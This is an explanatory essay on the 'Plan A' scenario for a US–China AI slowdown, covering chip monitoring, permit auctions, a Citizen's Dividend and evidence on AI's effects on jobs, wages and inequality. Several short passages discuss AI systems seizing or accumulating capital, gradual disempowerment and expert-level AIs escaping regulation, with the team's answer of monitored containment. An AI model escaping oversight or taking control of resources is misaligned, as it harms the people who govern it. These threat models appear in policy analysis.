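In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the steps. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the two governments can order them to sell only to licensed buyers. Officials then trace existing chips through sales records, and the team expects them to find 98.5%. All these chips go into registered data centres, which inspectors from the other country can enter. Kokotajlo says the first monitoring devices would cost less than $10 billion and monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

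Companies could keep training and selling models, but only below a ceiling on ability that both governments raise together. They would have to publish their research, so none could profit much from a secret discovery and others could catch up. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers would then use AI systems at that level to work on alignment, making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. If either country abandoned the deal, the data centres built since the deal began would be destroyed, so a new race would not start with far more compute than the old one.

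### Why a permit raises money

In addition to the ceiling on AI capability, a separate cap limits the amount of AI. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's rule that production of robots and compute may grow "only" fourfold each year. According to *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, governments auction permits for this capacity and pay citizens from the proceeds. Companies can trade the permits afterwards. The cap fixes the number of robots, and the auction determines the price. With a tax, governments would set the price and companies would decide how many robots to build.

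Suppose three companies each want to run one robot. After all other costs, the first would gain $50,000 a year from its robot, the second $30,000 and the third $20,000. The government auctions two yearly permits, and the winners pay the highest losing bid. The third company drops out when the price reaches $20,000, so the other two pay $20,000 each and the government collects $40,000. The winners keep $30,000 and $10,000. If the government had given them the permits for free, they would have kept all $80,000.

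The $20,000 is the permit's scarcity value, which exists only because another company wants a permit and can't get one. With three permits for three companies, the price would fall to zero. The cap also means that the third company's robot never gets built and its $20,000 gain is lost. Trading can reduce such losses. If a fourth company found a use worth $45,000, it could buy the second company's permit for between $30,000 and $45,000, and the number of robots would stay the same.

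Such a market can also be justified for reasons unrelated to safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes one to reward efficiency, which would save energy and help academics and smaller companies compete.

### The Citizen's Dividend

In Plan A, the US government pays most of the permit fees to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The figures below come from the scenario, as reported by Rodriguez and Cox, the review, and Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*.

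| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2032 | The US cap allows 80 million robots and as much compute as 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. The dividend is $45,000 per adult. |
| 2033 | 60 million AI agents work nonstop at 20 times human speed. US output grows by more than 80% a year. |
| 2035 | AI pauses at about the level of top human experts. The dividend reaches $1 million. |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs. |
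| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives. The dividend reaches $10 million. |

If the agents of 2033 worked as well as people, they would do as much as about five billion people working 40 hours a week.

The scenario's permit price is around $200,000 per robot. If the number of robots had quadrupled in a year, 60 million of the 80 million would be new. Permits for them would raise $12 trillion, or about $44,000 for each of roughly 270 million American adults, which is almost exactly the dividend for 2032. The United States would also send an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults elsewhere, excluding China, which would have its own boom. That would cost another $4.8 trillion, so permits for compute would also have to raise a large sum. An American would still receive more than 37 times as much as a foreigner.

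The later figures are less certain. Alexander gives $25,000 for 2033 and $1.6 million for 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. A dividend of $1 million would cost $270 trillion a year, more than twice what the world now produces, so it depends on extraordinary growth. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

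AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar estimate by a different method. It uses government data on what each industry buys from the others, and finds that fully automated physical production could double roughly every year. Most economists expect far less. Economists in a large survey who were asked to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some doubted any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, which none has done before. They pointed to limits on energy, chips and construction.

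Much of this disagreement is about robots. If robots can build power plants, chip factories and more robots, those limits ease quickly. In the discussion of the plan, the team argued that companies close to automating all AI research would probably be close to having capable robots too. A commenter with long experience of industrial sites disagreed, calling even folding sheet metal a "brutally difficult" problem for machine learning and expecting permits and logistics to take years. The team's argument is plausible for designing robots, but faster thinking can't remove all the time needed to test and build them.

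### Safety before redistribution

Many safety advocates rank redistribution below keeping control of AI, because no payment scheme would survive if people lost that control. A government can pay a dividend only if it can collect the money, and AI systems that ran the factories, the power supply and the armed forces could ignore its demands.

Growiec and colleagues accept this, although redistribution is their subject. They describe an economy in which AI systems own part of the capital, either because companies handed them more and more decisions to stay competitive, a form of gradual disempowerment, or because the systems took it by force. A 50% tax on asset income of 100 raises 50 if people own all the assets, but only 5 if AI systems that no government can tax own 90% of them. In their worst case, AI takes everything and sets human incomes at any level, possibly zero, and redistribution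 policies "become irrelevant". All their policy analysis assumes that humanity avoids this.

Some advocates think even Plan A is too risky. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if governments adopt it, and calls that "playing Russian roulette with everyone". One commenter on the plan put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading laboratories kept advancing much as they do now. That commenter wanted to restrict research itself, since a much more efficient algorithm might make dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. Another proposed destroying the chip factories and their equipment, and guessed that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

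The scenario includes a milder alternative called Plan S, a nearly complete halt of unspecified length. It would leave little new capacity to auction, so it could not fund anything like the Citizen's Dividend. The team told commenters that Plan S or dismantling the chip industry might be even better than Plan A. But the team fears that a halt would eventually break down, and that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a bigger advantage if nobody else had advanced AI.

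Payments depend on safety, but governments couldn't wait until the safety problem was solved to start them. In Plan A the dividend starts eight years before superintelligence, because AI below the ceiling already takes most jobs. People who had lost their wages and received nothing would have little reason to support a long slowdown. Solving the control problem wouldn't spread the wealth either, since perfectly controlled AI could still make a few owners immensely rich. The case for putting safety ahead of payments is stronger the more likely loss of control is.

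### Getting governments to agree

China and the United States would have to agree on how many robots each could have. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely supportive review of the plan, predicts that this would be the hardest part to negotiate. An equal number per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on current numbers. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The review suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement and adding them a year or two later.

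*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* surveys responses to the plan, including the objection that China would accept equality in AI but not American superiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. The blogger who compiled it answers that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. In early 2020, hardly anyone expected that Western countries would soon close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars. The response to Covid showed that governments can act drastically in a crisis, but each government could act without first reaching a deal with a rival.

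Another critic pointed out that the plan treats China as a single actor, though its leaders might refuse a deal that made their citizens rich but weakened their own power. Someone replied that China has far less compute than the United States, so without a deal its leaders would probably lose the race and might lose their power or their lives. This argument would persuade China's leaders only if they believed superintelligence was close, and the person who made it conceded that these leaders seem to treat AI as an ordinary economic and military technology.

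The deal could also come too late for workers. The reviewer's central forecast is that, if governments do nothing, a large shock to jobs will come in 2031, a year before the robot cap and the dividend. Voters might then demand a limit in the United States before China is ready to match it.

### Cheating and breakdown

A government could hide some chips and train more capable AI in secret. In one branch of the scenario, China does this with the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, when the world has about 200 million. Replying to the survey of responses, a member of the team estimated a chance of about 10% that such a project would match top human experts by 2040 without detection, and a chance of about 50% that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. By these estimates, open breakdown is a much bigger danger than successful cheating.

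A breakdown of the deal would be more dangerous because the plan allows so much growth. A new race could use all the compute built in the meantime, and AI would advance faster than if there had been no deal. The plan proposes destroying the new data centres and robots, but the reviewer doubts how reliable this would be. The governments would also have to do it during a crisis, perhaps when millions of people lived on income from those machines. However, researchers would have learned more about alignment by then, which would make a new race somewhat safer.

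Some critics don't believe people could control AI this capable. One argued that millions of AI systems as clever as the best mathematicians would escape any regulation. The team replied that the systems would work under close monitoring in data centres designed to contain them, and that governments could pause at a lower level of capability if this failed.

### State power

Several critics said that tracking every AI chip would require a surveillance state. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres. These would have to register and accept inspections, much as American drug factories and pharmacies already do for medicines such as Xanax. An AI chip such as the H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not cover ordinary phones and laptops. If phone and laptop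 production grew to about twice today's level, governments might have to tax these devices or require designs that can't train AI.

He concedes that the plan would ban new models with published weights after 2030, but thinks companies may by then have stopped giving away models that cost billions to train. This argument is less convincing for public models like Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers never meant to recover the cost from sales. Plan A is meant to spread power by making companies publish their methods instead. The team expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. But Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish, which would give it more control over AI and leave the public with less access.

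### Lost growth

A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if superintelligence is not close, slowing AI down delays useful inventions without any benefit. The survey of responses quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, among those who see how capable AI will become as the main question. The blogger agrees that adopting the plan would be a very big mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

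The cap on robots and compute would do little harm in that case. If the economy grew by 3.5% a year, companies would probably never want to quadruple the number of robots annually, so the limit would not hold them back. The permits would then be worth almost nothing, and there would be no dividend. The ceiling on ability would do more harm, because it could block useful models even in a slowly growing economy. Alexander replies that nobody expects governments to adopt the full plan until the danger is much more obvious, around 2028 or 2029. If the team is right about growth, the restricted economy would still expand faster than any in history.

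### A treasury that wants more permits

A government that relied on permit fees would be tempted to sell whatever number of permits raised the most money, which may be above or below the safe number. In the example with three companies, it would earn $30,000 from one permit, $40,000 from two and nothing from three. If only one robot were safe, the government would be tempted to sell a second permit for the extra $10,000. It would have no financial reason to issue a third, even if three robots were safe.

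Voters could add to the pressure. Alexander says the dividend is tied to compute and rises with production, so Hamilton Nolan's warning about citizens who come to think like investors applies here too. The reviewer sees some risk that the cap would divide the parties, with Democrats demanding a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans demanding a loose one to create wealth. Once most people lived on the dividend and few had jobs to protect, both parties might prefer a loose cap.

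The agreement provides some protection, because neither country could raise its cap alone and more permits would not raise the limit on what AI can do. But both treasuries would want the money from extra permits, so the two governments might agree to raise the cap together, and the extra compute would make any later breakdown of the agreement more dangerous.

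## What automation and AI have done to jobs, wages and inequality

In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 59.3% of Americans aged 16 and over had jobs in November 2026, down from 59.6% a year earlier. AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work. But workers in their early twenties are losing ground in the occupations that AI can do best, and the labour share is at a record low. Researchers disagree about how much of either change AI has caused.

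### Industrial robots

Before generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, the best evidence on automation came from studies of industrial robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets and found that employment and wages did worse where industries had installed more robots. They later attributed much of the growth in US wage inequality since 1980 to the automation of routine tasks, which held down the pay of the people who used to do them.

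Studies elsewhere found less harm to employment. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs offset the factory jobs lost to robots, and that most factory workers stayed with their employers, often doing different tasks. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in several rich countries and found that robots raised productivity without clearly reducing total employment, although less-skilled workers' share of employment fell. So the same machines can have different effects in different countries, perhaps because employers in some have stronger reasons to retrain their staff.

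Comparing places or groups also can't show how many jobs a whole country has lost. Suppose two towns have 100 jobs each. One installs robots and falls to 95 jobs, while the other grows to 105 because displaced workers move there. The gap between the towns is 10 jobs, but the country has lost none. If the second town had stayed at 100, the gap would be only 5, yet the country would have lost 5 jobs. Most studies of AI have the same limitation, because they compare occupations that AI can affect a lot with those it can't.

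### The US labour market in late 2026

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% (November) | 4.5% a year earlier | People who have stopped looking for work |
| Labour share of businesses outside farming | 52.7% (third quarter) | 52.8% a quarter earlier | The reason for the change |
| Announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI | 142,393 (January to November) | 54,694 in the same months of 2025 | Jobs that employers never filled |

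Unemployment fell mainly because fewer people were looking for work. Employment fell by 123,000 over the year, while the labour force (people with jobs or looking for one) shrank by about a million (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If the same share of the population had stayed in the labour force, and the extra people had all looked for work without finding it, the unemployment rate would have been about 5%.

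Few of the people who left seem to have given up on finding a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 328,000 people who had looked for work in the past year and then stopped because they thought there were no jobs for them. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with mass layoffs of office workers. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, called the November figures "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job has one. But the graduate figure leaves out people under 25, the group with the most evidence of harm.

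The layoff figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and tracks the job cuts employers announce. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, or 28% of all cuts announced that month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The figure was 1,265 in October and 38,579 in May, as CME Group reported. A few big announcements can cause swings like these, so one month's figure means little. Cuts blamed on AI over the year total about nine for every 10,000 people in work.

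Some of those cuts may never happen, and others are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, gave AI as one reason for cutting 20–30% of its product-supply jobs, but it has set itself until 2030 to do so. Challenger also can't check the reasons employers give. Companies might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because automation sounds better to investors than weak sales, or they might replace people with AI without saying so.

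Announced job cuts of all kinds were 41% lower than in the first eleven months of 2025. A 92% fall in government cuts accounts for more than half of that drop (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts at technology companies rose 16%, so the overall drop may not mean that AI is doing little damage.

The labour share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what people produce in an hour. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly pay and benefits rose only 0.7% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Main Street Independent reported that, on the Commerce Department's measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the national income. Wages without benefits rose 3.0% in the year to November, less than the 3.7% rise in prices.

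This decline began in the early 2000s, so AI could be responsible for only the latest part of it. There is also little sign yet that the economy can grow without people. Output per hour has risen 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, and total hours worked have continued to rise, by 0.4% a year. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, hours would probably be falling, unless those workers were finding new jobs almost immediately.

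### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals can hide damage to a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such damage in payroll records from ADP, a company that processes other employers' pay. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks.

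Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

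Employment among young people fell by only about 2%, not 19%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. Young people are also less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment rose about 6%, and it rose about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, not from young workers leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. Layoff counts would therefore miss most of the effect. Unemployment benefits would also fail to reach most of the people affected, because in the United States they go to people who have already worked. However, a study of California by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, gives some evidence of more layoffs among graduates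 in exposed jobs.

How people use AI seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on requests to its model Claude, classified by whether the user hands over a task or asks for help with it. Young workers' employment has fallen most in occupations where people hand tasks over. When an occupation's measure of handing tasks over was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, employment at ages 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. Where people mostly used Claude as a helper, young workers did not fall behind, and employment of people in their forties grew slightly faster. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But the data cover only one AI company's customers, and Claude classified the requests.

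One explanation for the difference between age groups is that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while older workers also have tacit knowledge learned through practice, such as how to calm an angry client. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this link is no longer statistically significant when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. They therefore can't separate it from other things that have hurt recent graduates.

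Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salary trends between occupations more and less exposed to AI, although their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed jobs. So far, the clearest losers may be people who failed to get a job, and wage studies miss them because they cover only people in work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

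Other changes around the time of ChatGPT's release in 2022 may also have affected young workers' employment. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, technology companies ended a pandemic hiring boom, and many employers were getting used to remote work, which can make it harder to train beginners. Recent graduates had also lost schooling to Covid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth.

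| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Working from home | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. The occupations they affect most include construction, which has little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect, though, because it relies on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain the gap either. The result was essentially the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they removed technology firms.

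Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the margin of error runs from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher, so there may be no gap. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen whether the occupation is highly exposed or not, as one would expect if something other than AI had hurt graduates in general. But in occupations with few graduates, young people's employment has fallen in the most exposed and grown in the least exposed, which lost schooling can't easily explain.

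Adjusting for education may not be right. If AI harms graduates because it can reproduce the knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the study is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

The pandemic also affected the figures. Exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home, did unusually well in 2020, and a fall was likely afterwards. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations moved about 13 points in favour of the exposed ones by mid-2020 and has since moved about 30 points against them. The first 13 points of that reversal, which were complete by November 2022, only undid the boom. The end of the boom doesn't explain the other 17. AI is an obvious candidate because of the timing, but a study by Frank and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson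 and colleagues cite, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weaker hiring of juniors. Lambert and Schindler found that it explains much of the link, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records, the link remained. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles instead of payroll records.

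### Smaller effects in surveys and in Denmark

Government surveys show a much smaller gap than the payroll data. In the ADP records for young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it may miss jobs at new, small companies. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of the study, adds that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

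These surveys can't rule out a large effect either. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, to track how often young people without a job move into the most exposed occupations. About 2.65% did so each month, and that rate barely changed relative to the rate for people aged 30 to 49. But the survey includes so few young people in these occupations that the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so entry could have fallen by a quarter without the survey reliably detecting it.

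Other researchers find little effect on employment as a whole. A 2025 analysis by Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this analysis, and their own overall result agrees with it, since a fall in hiring at ages 22 to 25 is too small to change the total much. The two teams mostly answer different questions, though newspapers often present them as opponents.

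The Danish evidence is a more direct challenge because it concerns young workers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared employment changes where people had adopted AI with changes where they hadn't. They concluded that adoption was not the main cause of the decline in early-career employment in Denmark, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). This method measures who uses AI, whereas exposure only estimates who could. If exposed occupations are losing young workers at employers that don't use AI, something else must be involved.

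Studies of adoption also have weaknesses. A growing company may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, which would hide any jobs the AI replaced. A company that hasn't adopted AI may stop recruiting because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI. In both cases, AI would reduce hiring at a company that the researchers had classed as unaffected. Denmark's labour laws and mix of industries also differ from those of the United States, so AI could have a different effect there.

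Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The comparison with the American Community Survey ends in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has grown since. The payroll data themselves end in June 2026, so they can't show the effect of models released later. Companies can also stop hiring long before they learn how to do without their current staff, so weaker hiring could be the first stage of larger job losses, though it could also be a one-time adjustment.

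### Smaller gaps between workers in the same job

AI has tended to narrow the gap in performance between workers in the same job. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews the main studies. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those given ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better, and the people who had started out weakest gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one company and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and in some cases did slightly worse work.

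Employers are hiring fewer beginners even though AI helps beginners most. A support team, for example, might have five experienced agents, who each solve 4 problems an hour, and five beginners, who each solve 2, for a total of 30. If AI raises each beginner's rate to 3 and leaves the experienced agents at 4, the team can solve 35. But if customers still bring only 30 problems an hour, the company needs four beginners instead of five. One beginner loses their job even though AI has halved the performance gap between the two groups. If lower prices brought in more customers, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe in software, the company might keep all ten agents.

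Narrower gaps in performance also don't guarantee narrower gaps in pay. Companies decide whether to share the gains with staff, and neither study shows that they would. Sometimes the pay gap narrows because people at the top earn less. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in the fields most exposed to text and image generators got less work and earned less after these tools appeared. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the most successful may have suffered more than the rest.

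### Larger gains at large companies

The evidence points towards more inequality between companies. Babina and colleagues, whose work Marciniak also reviews, found that US companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. Most of the gain went to companies that were already large, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. Successful companies can afford more AI, so some of the growth may have caused the investment. But the companies also brought out more new products, which suggests that AI contributed to their growth. Since their employment grew, the finding does not support the idea that companies that use AI simply cut staff.

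Growth of this kind can still reduce the labour share. David Autor and colleagues showed that in the decades before generative AI, sales in many US industries had shifted towards a few highly productive "superstar" firms, which spend a smaller share of their income on staff. Suppose two companies each produce 100. One pays 70 in wages and the other pays 50, so workers receive 60% of the total. If the first shrinks to 50 and the second grows to 150, and each still spends the same share on wages, total wages are 35 plus 75. The labour share falls to 55%, even though no machine has replaced a worker.

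Some evidence links AI to a falling labour share in Europe. Minniti and colleagues found that the share fell more in regions that produced more AI inventions. However, their study measures where companies invent AI, which is often not where other companies use it to replace staff. The larger falls could reflect the growth of successful technology firms as much as automation.

The right policy depends on why the labour share is falling. Stronger competition law might raise it again if the cause is a few firms dominating their markets. If the cause is machines doing more of the work, competition would lower prices but would not restore the lost wages. Marciniak notes that published models and cheaper access to AI make it easier for new companies to compete, but that these companies still depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

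### Evidence and forecasts in the policy debate

Supporters of redistribution are right that workers' share of US income is at a record low on official measures, and that stock ownership is very unequal. Neither fact depends on AI, and either could justify higher taxes on capital today. The data don't support the stronger claim that AI has caused the fall in workers' share of income, and they don't show that AI is already replacing workers across the economy.

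Opponents of special AI policies are right that employment has held up, including in most occupations exposed to AI. Michel's claim that income has not shifted from labour to capital is weaker, because it depends on his choice of measure. The belief that new jobs will replace any that AI removes is also a forecast.

Current data support helping young people more than any other proposal, even if AI turns out to be only part of the reason they struggle to find work. Better unemployment insurance or wage insurance would do little for a graduate who never gets a first job. Anthropic's proposal would pay people who can't find a first job, but only once national unemployment reached about 10%. The payroll records suggest that this group could be struggling while unemployment is still at 4%.

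The case for permanent income support depends on forecasts, and experts' forecasts differ widely. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even if AI progress is extremely rapid, compared with 61.8% now. At today's population, that fall would mean about 19 million fewer people working or looking for work, a major change but far smaller than the collapse in Plan A. The economists are giving informed opinions about an economy that nobody has observed. They may be too cautious, because most of their experience comes from technologies that replaced some tasks and left people to do the rest.

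Better evidence should come fairly soon. Brynjolfsson's team now publishes its comparison of ages and occupations every month, in a dashboard described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). If experienced workers in exposed occupations also began to fall behind, and total hours fell while output kept growing, the pandemic and interest rates would be much harder to blame.

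## How income would be divided if AI could do most work

No country has automated most of its work, so forecasts of extreme inequality rely on economic models. Most of these models predict that AI would make the economy richer, but their predictions differ on how much of the extra income people could still earn by working.

A new version of the earlier ten-person example shows why that matters. Output is again 100 and the labour share 60%, so each person earns 6 from work. One person now owns 90% of the capital and receives 36 of the 40 it brings in, while the other nine split the remaining 4. Then AI triples output and the labour share falls to 5%. (All figures allow for inflation.)

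| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Total pay for work | 60 | 15 |
| Total income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| The owner's income | 42 | 258 |
| Each other person's income | 6.4 | 4.7 |

The nine lose more than a quarter of their income even though the economy triples in size. They would have gained if the labour share had stayed above about 12%, or if output had grown to more than 4.1 times its original level.

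### Tools, partial automation and full automation

Growiec and colleagues describe production with one equation:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output. K is physical capital, including buildings, ordinary machines, chips and robots. H is human thinking, and AI here means only the software. G combines human thinking and software into the instructions that machines need, and F combines machines with instructions to produce goods and services. Machines and instructions are complements, so neither is much use without the other.

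The labour share depends mainly on whether people and software are complements too, or whether software can replace people. A standard formula for G shows the difference. If people and software start with equal pay, people's part of the pay for thinking is:

Human share = H^ω ÷ (H^ω + AI^ω)

The number ω (omega) is negative for complements and between 0 and 1 for substitutes. In the table, human work stays fixed while the amount of AI increases.

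| Amount of AI | Human share if each needs the other (ω = −1) | Human share if either can do the whole job (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human work | 50% | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 90% | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 99% | 1% |

When work requires both people and AI, a large increase in the supply of AI lowers its price so much that total spending on AI falls, and wages rise because labor is now scarce by comparison. When AI can do the whole job, people have to compete with it on price.

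If AI remains a tool, as in the middle column, it always needs a person to use it. AI's share of income may jump at first, and inequality may jump with it because so few people own AI. Both later fall back towards their earlier levels.

In the second case, AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others. Suppose software drafts every contract, but a person must approve each one. The supply of approvers then limits the number of contracts, so approvers can charge a lot. Output rises further than in the first case and the period of higher inequality may last longer, but workers eventually regain a large share of income. This assumes that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If the only work left were surgery, most translators could not do it and would gain nothing from its high pay.

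The third case is transformative AI, which can do every essential task. Human work's share of income then falls towards zero. Software's share does too, because software is easy to copy. Chips and robots become the scarce resources, and their owners' share rises towards 100%. Software companies might still earn a lot until AI is running all the existing machines it can.

Some historical evidence supports this. Trammell notes that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railways' engineers or owners. But Growiec and colleagues assume that pay roughly follows what each input contributes. A company that controlled the only leading model could charge far more than that. Even if the assumption held, a developer that owned its data centres would profit from the shortage of chips.

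### Capital after full automation

Growiec and colleagues assume that ownership stays about as unequal as it is now. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that it would become much more unequal. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that extra tools were little use without extra workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 77 studies which found that, at least in the United States, capital has not been a good substitute for labour. If robots could use the extra tools, more capital would no longer raise wages or reduce returns much, and large fortunes could keep growing without falling returns to slow them.

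High returns would also make differences in saving matter more. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests 50%. After 30 years, the first family is 1.8 times as rich as the second if capital returns 5% a year, and 8 times as rich if it returns 20%. The rich may also earn higher returns from private companies, which now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

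Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. Many have grown quickly by importing machines that made their workers more productive, but that would no longer help much if production didn't need workers. Income from natural resources could not make up for the loss soon, since it is only about 5% of the world's income.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht says he found the essay hard to follow because it combines so many questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear matters a good deal for AI. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, if $100 of chips earns $40 in a year, the owner is only $10 richer after replacing what has worn out, so fortunes may grow more slowly than the capital share suggests.

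The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in these debates often go unstated. One is that people would keep their property. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay replied that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change would create new kinds of assets and the AIs would know better than people which to buy. Trammell and Patel's conclusion therefore depends on both full automation and people staying in control of AI.

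### Tasks that are hard to automate

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones expects the change to come slowly even if AI improves quickly. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer does calculations instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing. Jones calls tasks like that decision "weak links", because the slowest essential task limits the whole process.

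Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. Results like this depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If half of all inputs became unlimited, the standard formula would give a gain of 19% at an elasticity of 0.2, but 100% at 0.5. Tasks are complements at both values, and economists' estimates vary over a wider range than this.

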